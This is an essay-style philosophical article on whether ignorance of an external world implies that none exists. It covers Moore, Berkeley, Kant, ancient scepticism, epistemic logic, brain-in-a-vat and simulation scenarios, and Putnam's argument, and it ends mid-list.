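# Does Not Knowing Whether There Is an External World Show That There Is None?

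## What is the difference between not knowing and denying?

Philosophers ask whether anything exists independently of minds, and whether anyone can know that it does. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other. Suppose a doubter and a denier are looking at the same table. The doubter holds that nobody can know whether the table exists outside the mind, because all anyone has to go on is how it looks and feels. The denier holds that it does not exist outside the mind. Both disagree with the ordinary view that the table is there and that everybody in the room knows it. But the doubter's claim is about what people can know, while the denier's is about the table itself. If the table does exist outside the mind, the denier is wrong, but the doubter may still be right.

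The external world here means whatever exists independently of being experienced or thought about. People usually take it to be material, but it need not be. Realism is the view that an external world exists, whether or not we can know anything about it. Scepticism is the claim that we do not or cannot know whether there is one. Metaphysical denial is the claim that there is none. Its best-known form is idealism, the view that everything that exists is mental or depends on mind.

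Realism and metaphysical denial contradict each other, so at most one of them is true, but scepticism is compatible with either. A sceptic may go on believing in the table, as people believe many things they do not know, or may suspend judgement, neither believing nor disbelieving in it. But a denier who claims to know that there is no external world disagrees with the sceptic, who thinks nobody can know whether there is one.

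Solipsism also has two forms. A metaphysical solipsist holds that only his or her own mind exists, while a sceptical solipsist holds only that he or she cannot know that anything else does. Idealists need not be solipsists in either sense, since most believe in other people's minds, and some in God's.

Writers do not always use these words. Speaks (2007), in the course notes *Moore's proof of an external world*, calls both attitudes "skepticism". In his terms, a metaphysical sceptic argues that a set of beliefs is false, and an epistemic sceptic argues only that it is unjustified. In his example, one critic of belief in God argues that there is no God, and another argues only that we have no good reason to think there is one.

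Professional philosophers now treat idealism and scepticism as rival positions. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers and offered three answers on the external world: idealism, scepticism and non-sceptical realism. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 6.6% accepted or leaned towards idealism and 5.4% towards scepticism. The word "non-sceptical" in the third answer would be redundant if every realist thought we know that the external world exists.

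### A standard argument for scepticism

Most arguments for scepticism about the external world have much the same skeleton. The following version adapts one that Speaks sets out:

1. To know that something is so, a person must have evidence that rules out the possibility that it is not so.
2. Our only evidence about external things is experience, that is, how things appear to us.
3. Experience could be just as it is even if there were no external things.
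4. So our evidence never rules out the possibility that there are no external things (from 2 and 3).
5. So we cannot know that there are external things (from 1 and 4).

The argument depends heavily on step 3. Speaks supports his version of it with hallucination, in which a person has an experience that corresponds to no external thing. But ordinary hallucinations are local. Someone who hallucinates a dagger still has a body and real surroundings. To show that all our experience could be as it is with nothing outside, the sceptic needs a case in which all of it is hallucinatory at once. Speaks describes one in a companion argument. He imagines a "dreamworld" that contains no external objects apart from the dreamer, but in which everything seems to the dreamer exactly as it does in reality. Philosophers call this kind of situation a sceptical scenario. The companion argument then reaches its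 conclusion more directly. A person who cannot distinguish two situations cannot know which of them obtains. Nobody can distinguish reality from the dreamworld, so nobody can know which of the two they are in.

Speaks points out that both arguments start from a requirement on knowledge and then show that we fail to meet it. Their conclusions are therefore about our knowledge. Step 1 sets a standard, step 2 lists our evidence, and step 3 concerns what could be the case. Accepting all three does not commit anyone to a claim about what exists. A realist can check this by assuming that the table is real, which makes none of the steps false.

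Many philosophers respond to the sceptic by rejecting step 1, on the ground that knowledge does not require evidence against every possibility of error, however remote. If they are right, people know far more than the sceptic allows. But here too, raising or lowering the standard for knowledge does not change whether there is a table in the room.

G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher whose proof Speaks is discussing, was arguing against people who deny that there is an external world. Moore held up one hand and then the other, said "here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that at least two external things exist. Readers have often complained that this does nothing to answer a sceptic, who will ask how Moore knows that he has hands. Moore later replied that he had never meant to refute "Nobody knows that there are external objects", only "There are no external objects". This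 defence is fair up to a point. If two hands exist and hands are external things, then the denier is mistaken, whether or not anyone can satisfy the sceptic. But an idealist will dispute that hands are external things.

### What an idealist denies

George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish bishop who is the usual model of an idealist, denied the existence of matter, understood as stuff that exists whether or not any mind perceives it. He called his view immaterialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idealism* (2015), it is the doctrine that only ideas and the minds that have them, including God's, exist. Berkeley still thought that tables are real, but he held that they consist of ideas. He argued for this partly from the fact that we encounter tables only in perception.

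The sentence "there is no external world" can mean that nothing exists outside minds, or that ordinary things such as tables are mental. Berkeley accepted both claims, but others could accept one without the other. A philosopher might hold that tables are mental and that something else, which we never perceive, exists beyond all minds; Immanuel Kant came close to this view. Another might hold that nothing exists outside minds and that there are no tables either, because a table must be able to exist unperceived. Asked "Is there a table here?", this last philosopher answers no, while Berkeley answers yes like everyone else. The only question on which both disagree with the realist is whether the table could exist with no mind, human or divine, to perceive it.

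That is why Moore did more than assert that hands exist. He distinguished things "presented in space", which only one person can perceive and which exist only while perceived, from things "to be met with in space", which more than one person can perceive and which can exist unperceived. An after-image is an example of the first kind, and Moore thought a hand was an example of the second. Speaks imagines an idealist who grants that two hands exist but doubts that it follows that there are two things to be met with in space. To answer this idealist, the proof needs a further premise about what hands are, which the idealist will not grant.

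The word "idealism" has also been applied to people who do not deny that there is an external world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "epistemological" idealist as someone who accepts that something exists independently of the mind but holds that the mind's own activity shapes everything we can know about it. The entry recommends keeping the name "idealism" for the view that reality itself is mental. This is a good recommendation, because the opinion that we always know things from some point of view is very widespread and does not by itself entail that the things known are mental.

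### How philosophers told the two claims apart

In the fifth century BC, the Greek orator Gorgias of Leontini defended both a denial and a claim of ignorance, with a separate argument for each. According to Sextus Empiricus's summary of *On the Nonexistent*, Gorgias argued first that nothing exists; then that even if something exists, no one can know it; and finally that even if someone could know it, they could not explain it to anyone else.

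Gorgias based his argument for the denial on time and place. He reasoned that whatever exists is either eternal or has come into being. If it is eternal, it has no beginning, and so no limit. What has no limit is nowhere, since any place that held it would have to be larger than it, and what is nowhere does not exist. It cannot have come into being either. It could not have come from something that exists, since it would then exist already, or from something that does not exist, since that cannot produce anything. The reasoning is poor, because it infers that something has no limit in space from its having no beginning in time, but none of its premises are about knowledge.

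Gorgias defended his claim of ignorance by pointing out that people can think of a man flying, chariots racing across the sea, or the monster Scylla, and that thinking of these things does not make them exist. He concluded that thought does not grasp what exists, although the examples show at most that thinking of a thing does not guarantee its existence. He introduced this argument with the words "even if anything exists", setting aside his denial that anything exists for the sake of discussion. The claim of ignorance is his fallback if the denial fails, and he never uses it to support the denial.

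The details of Gorgias's work may not be reliable, since Rodriguez (2019) reports in *Untying the Gorgianic 'Not'* that it survives only in two summaries, which diverge. Taken at face value, the work also seems to refute itself, because, as Caston observes in *Gorgias on Thought and its Objects*, at least the treatise exists, and somebody wrote it to inform others. Gorgias's denial is also broader than an idealist's, since if nothing exists, there are no minds. Bett (2020) argues in *Gorgias' Περὶ τοῦ μὴ ὄντος and Its Relation to Skepticism* that the later Greek sceptics did not regard the work as sceptical.

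Those sceptics had a stricter idea of what a sceptic is. Sextus Empiricus, the main surviving author of the Pyrrhonian school, opens his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* (in the translation on the Perseus Digital Library) by saying that people who search for something either find it, declare that nobody can find it, or keep searching. Aristotle, Epicurus and the Stoics believed that they had found the truth. Carneades and other members of Plato's Academy declared that nobody could. Sextus reserved the word "sceptic" for those who keep searching. The doubter at the table has concluded that nobody can know, and so is not a sceptic by this definition either. Sextus would take a third position, declining to say whether the table exists outside the mind and also declining to say that the answer cannot be found.

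The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* describes how Sextus nevertheless argued, or seemed to argue, that grammar, music theory and other disciplines do not exist. On one reading, which Richard Bett defends, Sextus gave only the case against these disciplines because others had already given the case for them, and he expected a reader who weighed the two to suspend judgement. He treated bodies, place and time similarly, and ended up unable to say whether bodies exist. An argument that something does not exist can therefore be part of a strategy for suspending judgement about it.

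Myles Burnyeat thought that no one in antiquity doubted the whole external world. His lecture is best known for the thesis that no ancient philosopher was an idealist, and that none could have been before Descartes. His reason, quoted by Delcomminette (2024) in *Idealism and Greek Philosophy*, was that Greek thought rested on an "unquestioned, unquestioning assumption of realism". Greek sceptics doubted whether honey is really sweet, but on Burnyeat's account they did not treat their own bodies as part of an outside world that might not exist, as Descartes did in the seventeenth century. Burnyeat (1982), in *Idealism and Greek Philosophy*, considers some texts that seem to count against this view. Metrodorus of Chios, for example, is supposed to have said that we do not know whether anything exists or nothing does. But only Cicero reports that remark, and it introduced a book on nature that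 went on to explain the weather in terms of atoms. Burnyeat adds that if anyone had come close to Descartes's doubt, the ancient compilers of sceptical opinions would have made a point of saying so.

The Cyrenaics, a school that traced itself to a follower of Socrates, are a harder case. They held that we grasp only our own affections, such as being warmed or "sweetened", and never the outer things that cause them. In one passage, Sextus reports them as saying that the outer cause "perhaps exists", which sounds like doubt. In another, he reports them as saying that only affections exist, which is outright denial. O'Keefe (2015), in *The sources and scope of Cyrenaic skepticism*, sets both aside. The denial conflicts with every other report of the school, and Sextus needed it for a polemic against music teachers. The "perhaps" probably reflects Sextus's own vocabulary, and in the remaining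 reports the Cyrenaics take some outer cause for granted. On O'Keefe's reading, a Cyrenaic who burns a hand will not say that a fire did it or that the cause is really hot, but does not doubt that something did it.

Gabriel (2007), in *Zum Außenweltproblem in der Antike*, calls Burnyeat's thesis historically and systematically false, citing Sextus and the Neoplatonist Plotinus. Delcomminette opposes it with the view of Paul Natorp, who found a kind of idealism underlying Greek philosophy, nearer to Kant's than to Berkeley's. The best evidence on their side is Sextus's far-reaching doubts about bodies. But doubting whether there are bodies is different from what Descartes did, which was to treat his own mind as the one certain thing and ask whether anything existed beyond it. These examples count less against Burnyeat's narrower claim, that no ancient author did this, than against his claim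 that none could have become an idealist.

By the eighteenth century both positions were familiar enough for the German philosopher Christian Wolff to classify them, and he seems to have been the first to use "idealism" as a label in a classification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolff first divided sceptics, who doubt that knowledge is possible and so refuse to defend any positive claim, from dogmatists, who put forward doctrines. He divided dogmatists into dualists, who accept both bodies and spirits, and monists, who accept only one kind of thing. Monists are either materialists or idealists, and idealists are either pluralists, who accept many spirits, or "egoists", who accept only themselves. Egoism is now called metaphysical solipsism. Idealists and materialists are therefore both dogmatists in this scheme, while sceptics are not. Someone who denies that matter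 exists holds a doctrine about what there is, and that doctrine needs defending just as much as the claim that there is only matter.

Kant lectured on metaphysics from a textbook that followed Wolff's scheme closely, but his own use of "idealism" shifted. In the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he wrote that an idealist is "not someone who denies the existence of external objects", but someone who thinks that we can never be completely certain of them. Two years later, in the *Prolegomena*, he defined idealism as the assertion that there are none but thinking beings. Mattey's *Lecture Notes* traces these shifts and the many adjectives that went with them. The two labels that lasted appear in the second edition of the *Critique* (1787). Problematic idealism, which Kant attributed to Descartes, is the view that we cannot prove the existence of things in space. Dogmatic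 idealism, which he attributed to Berkeley, is the view that the existence of such things is false and impossible. The Kant Lexicon's *Idealism* explains that "dogmatic" refers to a method: the dogmatic idealist tries to establish the denial by analysing concepts, for instance by finding a contradiction in the idea of matter.

Kant thought that dogmatic and problematic idealists called for different replies. He tried to remove the contradiction supposed by the dogmatic idealist by arguing that space is not a feature of things as they are apart from our experience. He treated the problematic idealist with more respect, praising the refusal to judge decisively before anyone has found a sufficient proof, and he set out to provide that proof.

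Even so, Kant himself sometimes blurred the distinction. In the *Prolegomena* he wrote that Descartes thought everyone "at liberty to deny the existence of the corporeal world", because nobody could ever prove it satisfactorily. Mattey finds the remark puzzling, since Descartes believed he had proved it in the last of his *Meditations*. The remark is also puzzling because the lack of a proof may leave people at liberty to doubt that there are bodies, but does not obviously leave them at liberty to deny it.

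## Does denial follow from ignorance?

Kant's remark about Descartes would be correct if "there are no bodies" followed from "nobody can prove that there are bodies". But this kind of inference fails as a general rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. If not knowing whether something is so showed that it is not so, the number would not be even. It would not be odd either, since nobody knows whether it is odd, but a whole number has to be one or the other.

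*Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance* (2023) defines being ignorant whether something is so as knowing neither that it is so nor that it is not. By that definition, being ignorant whether there is an external world is the same as being ignorant whether there is none, so this ignorance alone cannot favour either answer. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) distinguishes this from ignorance as unknown truth, in which something is so and a person does not know it. A sceptic who said we are ignorant of the external world in this second sense would be conceding that it exists.

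### A model with two worlds

The external world may be a special case, so we should check the inference for it directly. The sceptic holds that nobody knows that there is an external world, and nobody knows that there isn't. To show that this does not imply there is no external world, we need only describe one consistent situation in which the sceptic is right and an external world exists.

Logicians standardly say that a person knows something if and only if it is true in every possible world that the person's information leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) introduces this idea with the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. A hen clucks there all the time, so Zoe knows that there is a hen. If there is a dog, it never barks. Her information fits both a yard with a dog and a yard without one, so she does not know whether there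 is a dog.

Suppose world M contains matter, while world N contains only minds and their experiences, and everything seems exactly the same to people in both. If experience is the only information anyone has, nobody in either world can tell which one they are in.

Kp and K(not-p) are both false in M. People in M know something only if it is true in both worlds, but p is false in N and not-p is false in M. People in N have the same two worlds to consider, so Kp and K(not-p) are false there too.

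| World | Is there an external world? | Does anyone know that there is? | Does anyone know that there is not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Yes | No | No |
| N | No | No | No |

Scepticism is true in both M and N, but denial is false in M and realism is false in N. So neither denial nor realism follows from scepticism.

Even deeper ignorance does not support denial. People in M know that they do not know whether there is an external world, because that is true in both worlds. Nobody knows the answer in any world of the model, so their ignorance is not just bad luck. A sceptic in M who says that nobody *can* know whether there is an external world is therefore right about every world in the model, yet the external world still exists.

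An idealist might object that M is not a possible world, because the idea of matter contains a contradiction. If the idealist can show this, we should rule out M. N is then the only world left, and anyone who has followed the proof knows that there is no external world. The idealist would have reached this denial from the contradiction rather than from ignorance.

### Why the implication runs only one way

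Nobody can know something false, so Kp implies p. For example, if Zoe knows that there is a hen in the yard, there is a hen in the yard. It follows that not-p implies not-Kp, so if there is no external world, nobody knows that there is one.

The converse is that if nobody knows that there is an external world, there is none. This is equivalent to saying that if there is an external world, somebody knows that there is. Neither logic nor the meaning of "know" guarantees this, and a sceptic who believes in the external world rejects it. Arguing from ignorance to denial may be appealing partly because people confuse the sound implication with its converse.

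Even the sound implication yields only half of scepticism, that nobody knows p. The other half is that nobody knows not-p, and a denier who claims to know not-p rejects it. Berkeley makes this point in the opening conversation of *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713). Hylas, who believes in matter, calls Philonous a sceptic for denying it. When Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, asks what a sceptic is, Hylas says it is someone who doubts everything, and agrees that to doubt is to be in suspense between affirming and denying. Philonous replies that someone who denies matter is then no more in doubt about it than someone who affirms it, and Hylas has to change his definition. This fits Berkeley's aim, which Grayling, in *Berkeley's Argument for Immaterialism*, describes as the refutation of scepticism.

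Nobody can learn that there is no external world by deducing it from the premise that nobody can know whether there is one, whatever further premise is added. Suppose the deduction is valid and someone knows both premises. They can then come to know that there is no external world. But in that case somebody can know whether there is one, so the starting premise is false and they could not have known it.

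Some philosophers would resist the step from knowing the premises to knowing the conclusion. Fred Dretske held that a visitor to a zoo can know that the animals in a pen are zebras without knowing that they are not disguised mules, although the second follows from the first. But this hardly helps a denier, since it would mean that the deduction does not give the denier knowledge either.

The denier has two better replies. One is to claim only that nobody has known the answer until now, and that the argument provides it. The other is to start from the premise that nobody can know that there *is* an external world, which leaves open that somebody might know that there is none. But the usual reasons for accepting this premise also support the claim that nobody can know that there is none.

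### The parity argument

The argument for scepticism in the previous section relied on the claim that our experience could be the same even if there were no external world. If a person in M cannot know that there is matter, because N would look the same, then for the same reason a person in N cannot know that there is none. So a denier who uses this argument to show that realists lack knowledge also shows that deniers lack it.

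Parity applies only to knowledge that rests on experience. People know without looking that there are no round squares, and a dogmatic idealist, in Kant's sense, claims to know in a similar way that there is no matter. The match between M and N neither counts against that claim nor supports it.

The parity argument assumes that if people in N cannot tell their world from M, people in M cannot tell theirs from N. Timothy Williamson rejects this. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, our evidence consists of what we know, not of our experiences. A person in M who knows that she has hands therefore has evidence that nobody in N has, even though their experiences match. She can rule out being in N, even though people in N cannot rule out being in M.

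We can change the model to fit by making M the only world left open to people in M, who then know that there is an external world. People in N still don't know whether there is one. They don't even know that they are ignorant, because for all they can tell they are in M, where people know. This arrangement is consistent with the logic of knowledge. Uzquiano writes in *Epistemic Logic* that Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book laid the foundations of the subject, kept the rule that nobody knows anything false but found implausible the principle that would make the relation between the worlds symmetrical.

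Williamson's account of evidence is controversial, but a realist can get the same lopsided result without it. Suppose that people in M and N have exactly the same evidence, and that it is good enough for them to know that there is an external world, provided there is one. Then people in M know that there is an external world. People in N don't know this, because it is false there, but they don't know that there is no external world either, because their evidence supports the opposite. A sceptic will ask what this evidence is and why it favours M when things would look the same in N. The strength of the realist's reply depends on how well the realist can answer this hard question.

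Other theories of knowledge treat the realist and the idealist alike. Robert Nozick held that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false. A realist in M would still believe in matter if there were none, and an idealist in N would still deny it if there were some, so neither of them knows. Nozick's condition may be too strict. Someone who left iced lemonade in the hot sun half an hour ago seems to know that it is no longer ice-cold, but would still believe this if by some freak it had stayed ice-cold.

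Ernest Sosa proposed instead that a belief must be safe, meaning that the person could not easily have held it on the same basis and been wrong. If a world without matter is a remote possibility for people in M, their belief in matter is safe. But if a world with matter is an equally remote possibility for people in N, a convinced idealist in N also has a safe belief. The realist has an advantage only if we add that the idealist's belief has a poor basis.

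None of these theories helps the denier argue from ignorance. If Williamson is right and we live in M, we know there is an external world, so the premise that we don't know this is false. If an idealist in N knows there is none, that is because the belief is safe and well based, not because anyone is ignorant.

### What attitude does scepticism support?

Some sceptical arguments show at most that nobody can be certain that there is an external world. Most people are less certain of what they had for breakfast a week ago than of their own names, but they may reasonably hold beliefs about both. Such arguments therefore support believing in the external world with less than complete confidence.

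It is less clear what to believe if nobody *knows* that there is an external world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it plausible that someone who knows that they do not know something is not justified in believing it and should suspend judgement. But a person with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery can admit to not knowing that it will lose and still, it seems, reasonably believe that it will. If so, a sceptic about knowledge may go on believing in the external world.

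Some sceptics go further and say that we have no justification for believing in an external world at all. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes scepticism about the external world as the claim that we lack reasons to believe any proposition about things outside our minds. If we equally lack reasons to disbelieve, we should suspend judgement. Suspending judgement involves having considered the question, so someone who has never thought about whether the number of stars is even has not suspended judgement about it, though someone who has thought about it and found nothing to settle it may justifiably do so. But if suspending judgement is the only justified attitude to the external world, then disbelieving in it is unjustified, just as believing in it is. To justify disbelief by pointing to a lack of reasons, the denier would have to show that the two sides are not balanced, for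 example because a world with matter is less probable or less simple.

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Two Types of Skepticism*, thinks that the phrase "scepticism about the external world" encourages people to confuse these attitudes. Like Speaks, he separates scepticism about knowledge from scepticism about existence, and he argues that people who accept the first often think they have cast doubt on the world itself. They have shown only that its existence is doubtable, meaning that we can coherently doubt it, and not that it is doubtful, which would require some reason against it. We can doubt that New York exists, since we are not absolutely certain of it, but calling its existence doubtful would be a misuse of language. What is doubtable also depends on who is doubting. Someone in pain cannot doubt that they are in pain, though other people can, and God could be certain of the external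 world even if we cannot. McGinn concludes that scepticism about knowledge shows a defect in us, not in the world.

McGinn's point about language is perhaps too simple, because people also call a thing "doubtful" when they have no idea whether it is so. But his logical point does not depend on the word. A reason to think we lack knowledge of something is not a reason to think it does not exist. McGinn adds that we have no direct arguments against the external world. This is too hasty, because Berkeley offered several and McGinn does not answer them.

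### Having no clear idea of a thing

People sometimes argue for denial from a different kind of ignorance. They have no clear idea of what a thing would be, so they conclude that it doesn't exist. John Locke replied to this argument in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (II.xxiii.5).

Locke thought that our idea of matter is only the idea of *something* in which the qualities we perceive exist, and that our idea of spirit is only the idea of something in which thinking, doubting and willing exist. We do not know what either of these things is. Locke held that from having no notion of spirit we "can no more conclude its non-existence" than we can deny that there are bodies because we have no clear idea of matter. Taken alone, this comparison shows only that anyone who accepts one denial for this reason must also accept the other, and a determined opponent could accept both.

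Locke gave a further reason when the Bishop of Worcester accused him of having almost discarded substance from the world. He replied that the existence of things does not depend on our ideas, and that many things may exist of which we have no idea. He imagined a countryman who says that the great church at Haarlem rests on something, but does not know what. It may rest on rock, gravel or wooden piles, and the countryman's ignorance does not change how well it is supported.

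Berkeley denied the existence of matter, but he agreed with Locke about this argument. In *The Third Dialogue*, Hylas complains that Philonous rejects matter because he has no idea of it, yet accepts spirit, of which he also has no idea. Philonous answers that he denies matter because the notion of it is inconsistent, not "merely because I have no Notion of it". He allows that many things may exist of which no human has or can have any idea, as long as they are possible. He adds that he has no reason to believe in matter, whereas he is aware of his own mind by reflection. Lack of a reason would justify him only in not believing in matter, so his denial has to rest on the inconsistency.

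Earlier in the same dialogue, Hylas says that we do not know whether bodies exist, and then that it is impossible for them to exist. His denial rests on an earlier concession, as he says himself, rather than on our ignorance. Philonous reminds him that he had conceded that existence outside all minds is either a contradiction or nothing at all.

### Premises that would fill the gap

To get from the limits of our knowledge or thought to the denial, an argument needs a linking premise, an added premise that connects what we can know with what exists. Philosophers have proposed several:

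- If there were an external world, we would have evidence of it, so lack of evidence counts against it.
- Knowledge and its object must match in kind, so we can know only mental things; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this assumption behind epistemological arguments for idealism.
- Bodies cannot exist unperceived if nobody can conceive of them existing unperceived, as Berkeley argued in his *Principles* (1710).
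- A theory that leaves us unable to know whether tables exist must be false; Berkeley claimed that doubts about the things we perceive vanish once we stop talking of their "absolute" or "external" existence.
- A statement about the world has meaning only if some possible experience would count for or against it, which is verificationism, and which would make talk of an undetectable external world meaningless, though not false.
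- Someone could know every truth there is, one truth at a time; this is the knowability principle, and it excludes an external world whose existence nobody could ever know.

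## Do sceptical scenarios contain an external world?

To defend the claim that our experience could be the same with no external world, philosophers usually describe a sceptical scenario. But in most of these scenarios, something outside the subject's mind produces the experience. The subject may be badly wrong about what the external world is like, but is right to think that there is one.

### What each scenario contains

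Descartes's first scenario was an ordinary dream. He recalled dreaming that he was sitting by the fire when he was really in bed, and asked how he could tell he was not dreaming now. A dreamer like this has false beliefs about the room, but the room, the bed and his body all exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*, some philosophers also object that dreams are less vivid and coherent than waking life.

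A sceptic can avoid this objection by supposing that an evil demon causes all our experiences. The encyclopedia's older entry, *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, describes a world that contains only the victim and the demon, and nothing physical. The demon exists whatever the victim believes, so there is something outside the victim's mind. But the demon is also a mind, and an idealist who believes in other minds could accept this whole scenario. Berkeley thought that God causes our perceptions, so his world differs from the demon's mainly in who causes them and why.

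Many materialists would say that the demon's world is impossible, because they think a mind is a complex physical system and could not exist without matter. To give materialists a scenario they can accept, modern sceptics describe a brain floating in a vat of nutrients, while a supercomputer stimulates it just as real objects would stimulate a normal brain. When the brain seems to see a tree, there is no tree nearby, but there is a brain, a vat and a computer. Since this scenario contains matter, sceptics cannot use it to show that there might be no matter.

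A computer simulation need not include a brain in a vat, since the simulated people might exist entirely within the program. But something still has to run the program. Even if it is a machine very unlike ours, in a universe with different laws, it does not depend on the simulated people's experience of it.

A lifelong dream comes closer to having no external world, provided that the dreamer has no sleeping body. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) points out that part of the dreamer's mind then plays the role of the demon. That part produces the dream without the dreamer noticing, so more exists than the dreamer experiences, though all of it is in the dreamer's mind.

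Chalmers also describes the Chaos Hypothesis, a scenario in which experiences are random and uncaused, and are as orderly as ours only by an enormous coincidence.

| Scenario | What produces the experience | Is anything outside the subject's mind? | Is anything outside all minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night's dream | A sleeping brain | Yes | Yes |
| Evil demon, with no matter | The demon's mind | Yes | No |
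| Brain in a vat | A computer | Yes | Yes |
| Computer simulation | A computer | Yes | Yes, unless the computer is itself mental |
| Lifelong dream, with no body | The dreamer's own mind | No | No |
| Uncaused experience, and nothing else | Nothing | No | No |

Brains in vats and simulations support only the claim that experience could be as it is even if external things were very unlike what we suppose. The standard sceptical argument needs the stronger premise that experience could be as it is with no external things. To doubt whether anything exists outside minds, a sceptic needs the demon, the bodiless dream or uncaused experience. A materialist will reject all of these as impossible, but must then defend materialism without assuming that there is matter.

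### Experience with no outside cause

Chalmers agrees that if the Chaos Hypothesis were true, there would be no tables or trees. Someone who accepted it would have to give up nearly every belief about the external world. He thinks the hypothesis is extraordinarily unlikely, though not impossible.

In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (2018), Chalmers rules out the Chaos Hypothesis by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. If I look at a tree, look away and look back, I have a similar experience each time, and if I reach out, I have the experience of touching bark. A lasting tree would explain why these experiences go together. So would a demon with a good memory, or a computer program. The Chaos Hypothesis offers no explanation. Bertrand Russell and others used the same kind of inference against demons and dreams,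 but Chalmers points out that a simulation seems to explain our experience rather well. Showing that the ordinary explanation is the best is therefore harder than ruling out a hypothesis that explains nothing.

Some physical theories predict that, in an infinite universe, particles will occasionally come together by chance to form brains with experiences just like ours. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. Chalmers argues that most Boltzmann brains would have irregular experiences, so the regularity of ours is evidence against our being Boltzmann brains. He adds that if we were Boltzmann brains, we could not trust the physics that led us to suspect it. Even if we might be Boltzmann brains, it would not follow that there might be no external world, because a Boltzmann brain is made of matter and exists in a physical universe.

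The older Stanford entry replies differently to scenarios with random causes. If our words get their meaning from stable causes in our surroundings, then a person whose experiences had no stable causes could not mean anything by "tree". The entry suggests that this person would have no contentful thoughts at all, and so could not think about a sceptical argument. That doesn't seem to follow, because the person might still be able to think "I am in pain" or "nothing causes my experiences" without having a word for trees.

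Inference to the best explanation will not satisfy a sceptic who demands certainty, but the Chaos Hypothesis also does little to help someone who denies the external world. Berkeley agreed with the realist that our orderly perceptions need a cause outside us, but disagreed about what that cause is.

### Putnam's argument that we are not brains in a vat

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth, and History* (1981) that one version of the vat scenario refutes itself. In that version, all sentient beings are, and always have been, brains in a vat. The automatic machinery that tends them came into existence by chance, so no scientist has ever told them about brains or vats.

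Putnam first considered what makes a picture or a word refer to something. Suppose there are no trees on Mars, and a Martian sees a blob of paint that happens to look like a tree. The Martian then has a mental image exactly like one of ours, but Putnam held that it is not an image of a tree, because no tree had any part in causing it, even indirectly. He thought the same applies to words, and the argument then runs as follows:

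1. People cannot refer to a kind of thing if they have had no causal contact with it, or with anything in terms of which they could describe it.
2. Brains that have always been in a vat have had no contact of the right sort with vats. A vat holds them, but they have never perceived one or learned about vats from anyone who has.
3. So the word "vat" in such a brain's language does not refer to vats.
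4. My word "vat" refers to vats.
5. So I am not a brain that has always been in a vat.

Putnam suggested that such a brain's word "tree" might refer instead to trees in the brain's experience, to the electrical impulses that cause that experience, or to the parts of the program that produce the impulses. On any of these readings, the brain is right when it thinks "here is a tree". But it is wrong when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", because it is not, for example, a part of a program inside another part of a program.

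Anthony Brueckner objected to step 4 by asking how I know that my word "vat" refers to vats, and not to parts of a program, if I do not know whether I am a brain in a vat. One answer is that I need to know only how quotation marks and "refers" work. Whatever language I speak, I can truly say that my word "vat" refers to vats, if it refers to anything. But the newer Stanford entry points out that this answer threatens step 3. If I may say this whatever my situation, I should also say it while supposing that I am a brain in a vat. I would then have no reason to accept that, if I were one, my word would fail to refer to vats.

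According to the same entry, Putnam started from what we already believe about brains, computers and language, and complained that the sceptic's talk of such things is "simply stolen from our world picture". He did not mean the argument to work for someone who has suspended all beliefs about the world. Understood this way, the argument may show that people with ordinary beliefs cannot consistently suppose that they have always been brains in a vat, but it does not help someone who is asking whether to hold those beliefs.

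Another common objection is that if the meanings of our words depend on surroundings we do not know, we do not know what we mean. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, denies that a causal theory of reference has this result.

Chalmers thinks that Putnam's argument fails because it depends on which words the sceptic uses. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but is chemically different. People there call it "water", but their word refers to their liquid, not ours. "Brain" may work in the same way, but words such as "cause", "three" and "philosopher" do not seem to. A sceptic can therefore avoid Putnam's argument by using only general words and saying "my mind gets its inputs from a simulation of a world". A person in a simulation could think this and be right.

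Thomas Nagel concluded that if a brain in a vat cannot think the truth about its own situation, then perhaps we cannot think the truth about ours, because we lack the concepts. Gary Ebbs replies that someone who accepts Putnam's view of reference cannot make sense of this worry, because it would require words for objects that nobody could describe in terms of anything in space and time. But a sceptic could take that as a reason to doubt Putnam's view.

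Putnam's argument also does not apply to a brain that someone put in a vat last night. Its owner grew up among trees and vats, so its words keep their ordinary meanings, at least for a while, and its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is true. Some philosophers rule this case out by appealing to the state of medical technology, but David Christensen argues that it is as powerful and plausible as Putnam's own. It is a much weaker reason, though, to doubt the whole external world. Chalmers imagines someone whose brain is in a laboratory in Tucson, connected to a simulation of a Las Vegas casino. That person is wrong about being in a casino, but still right that they were born in Sydney and that there is water in the oceans.

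Even if Putnam's argument succeeds, it does not prove that there is an external world, because the scenario it rules out also contains one, made up of brains, vats and machinery.

### Would a simulated world be real?

Chalmers thinks that if we had always been in a simulation, we would still have hands, and there would still be tables and trees. On his view, we would be mistaken only about what these things are ultimately made of.

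His 2003 argument compares the simulation with a combination of three other hypotheses:

- Computation underlies physics, so that particles consist of bits, much as molecules consist of atoms.
- Beings outside our space and time created the physical universe.
- Our minds are outside physical space and time, but interact with it.

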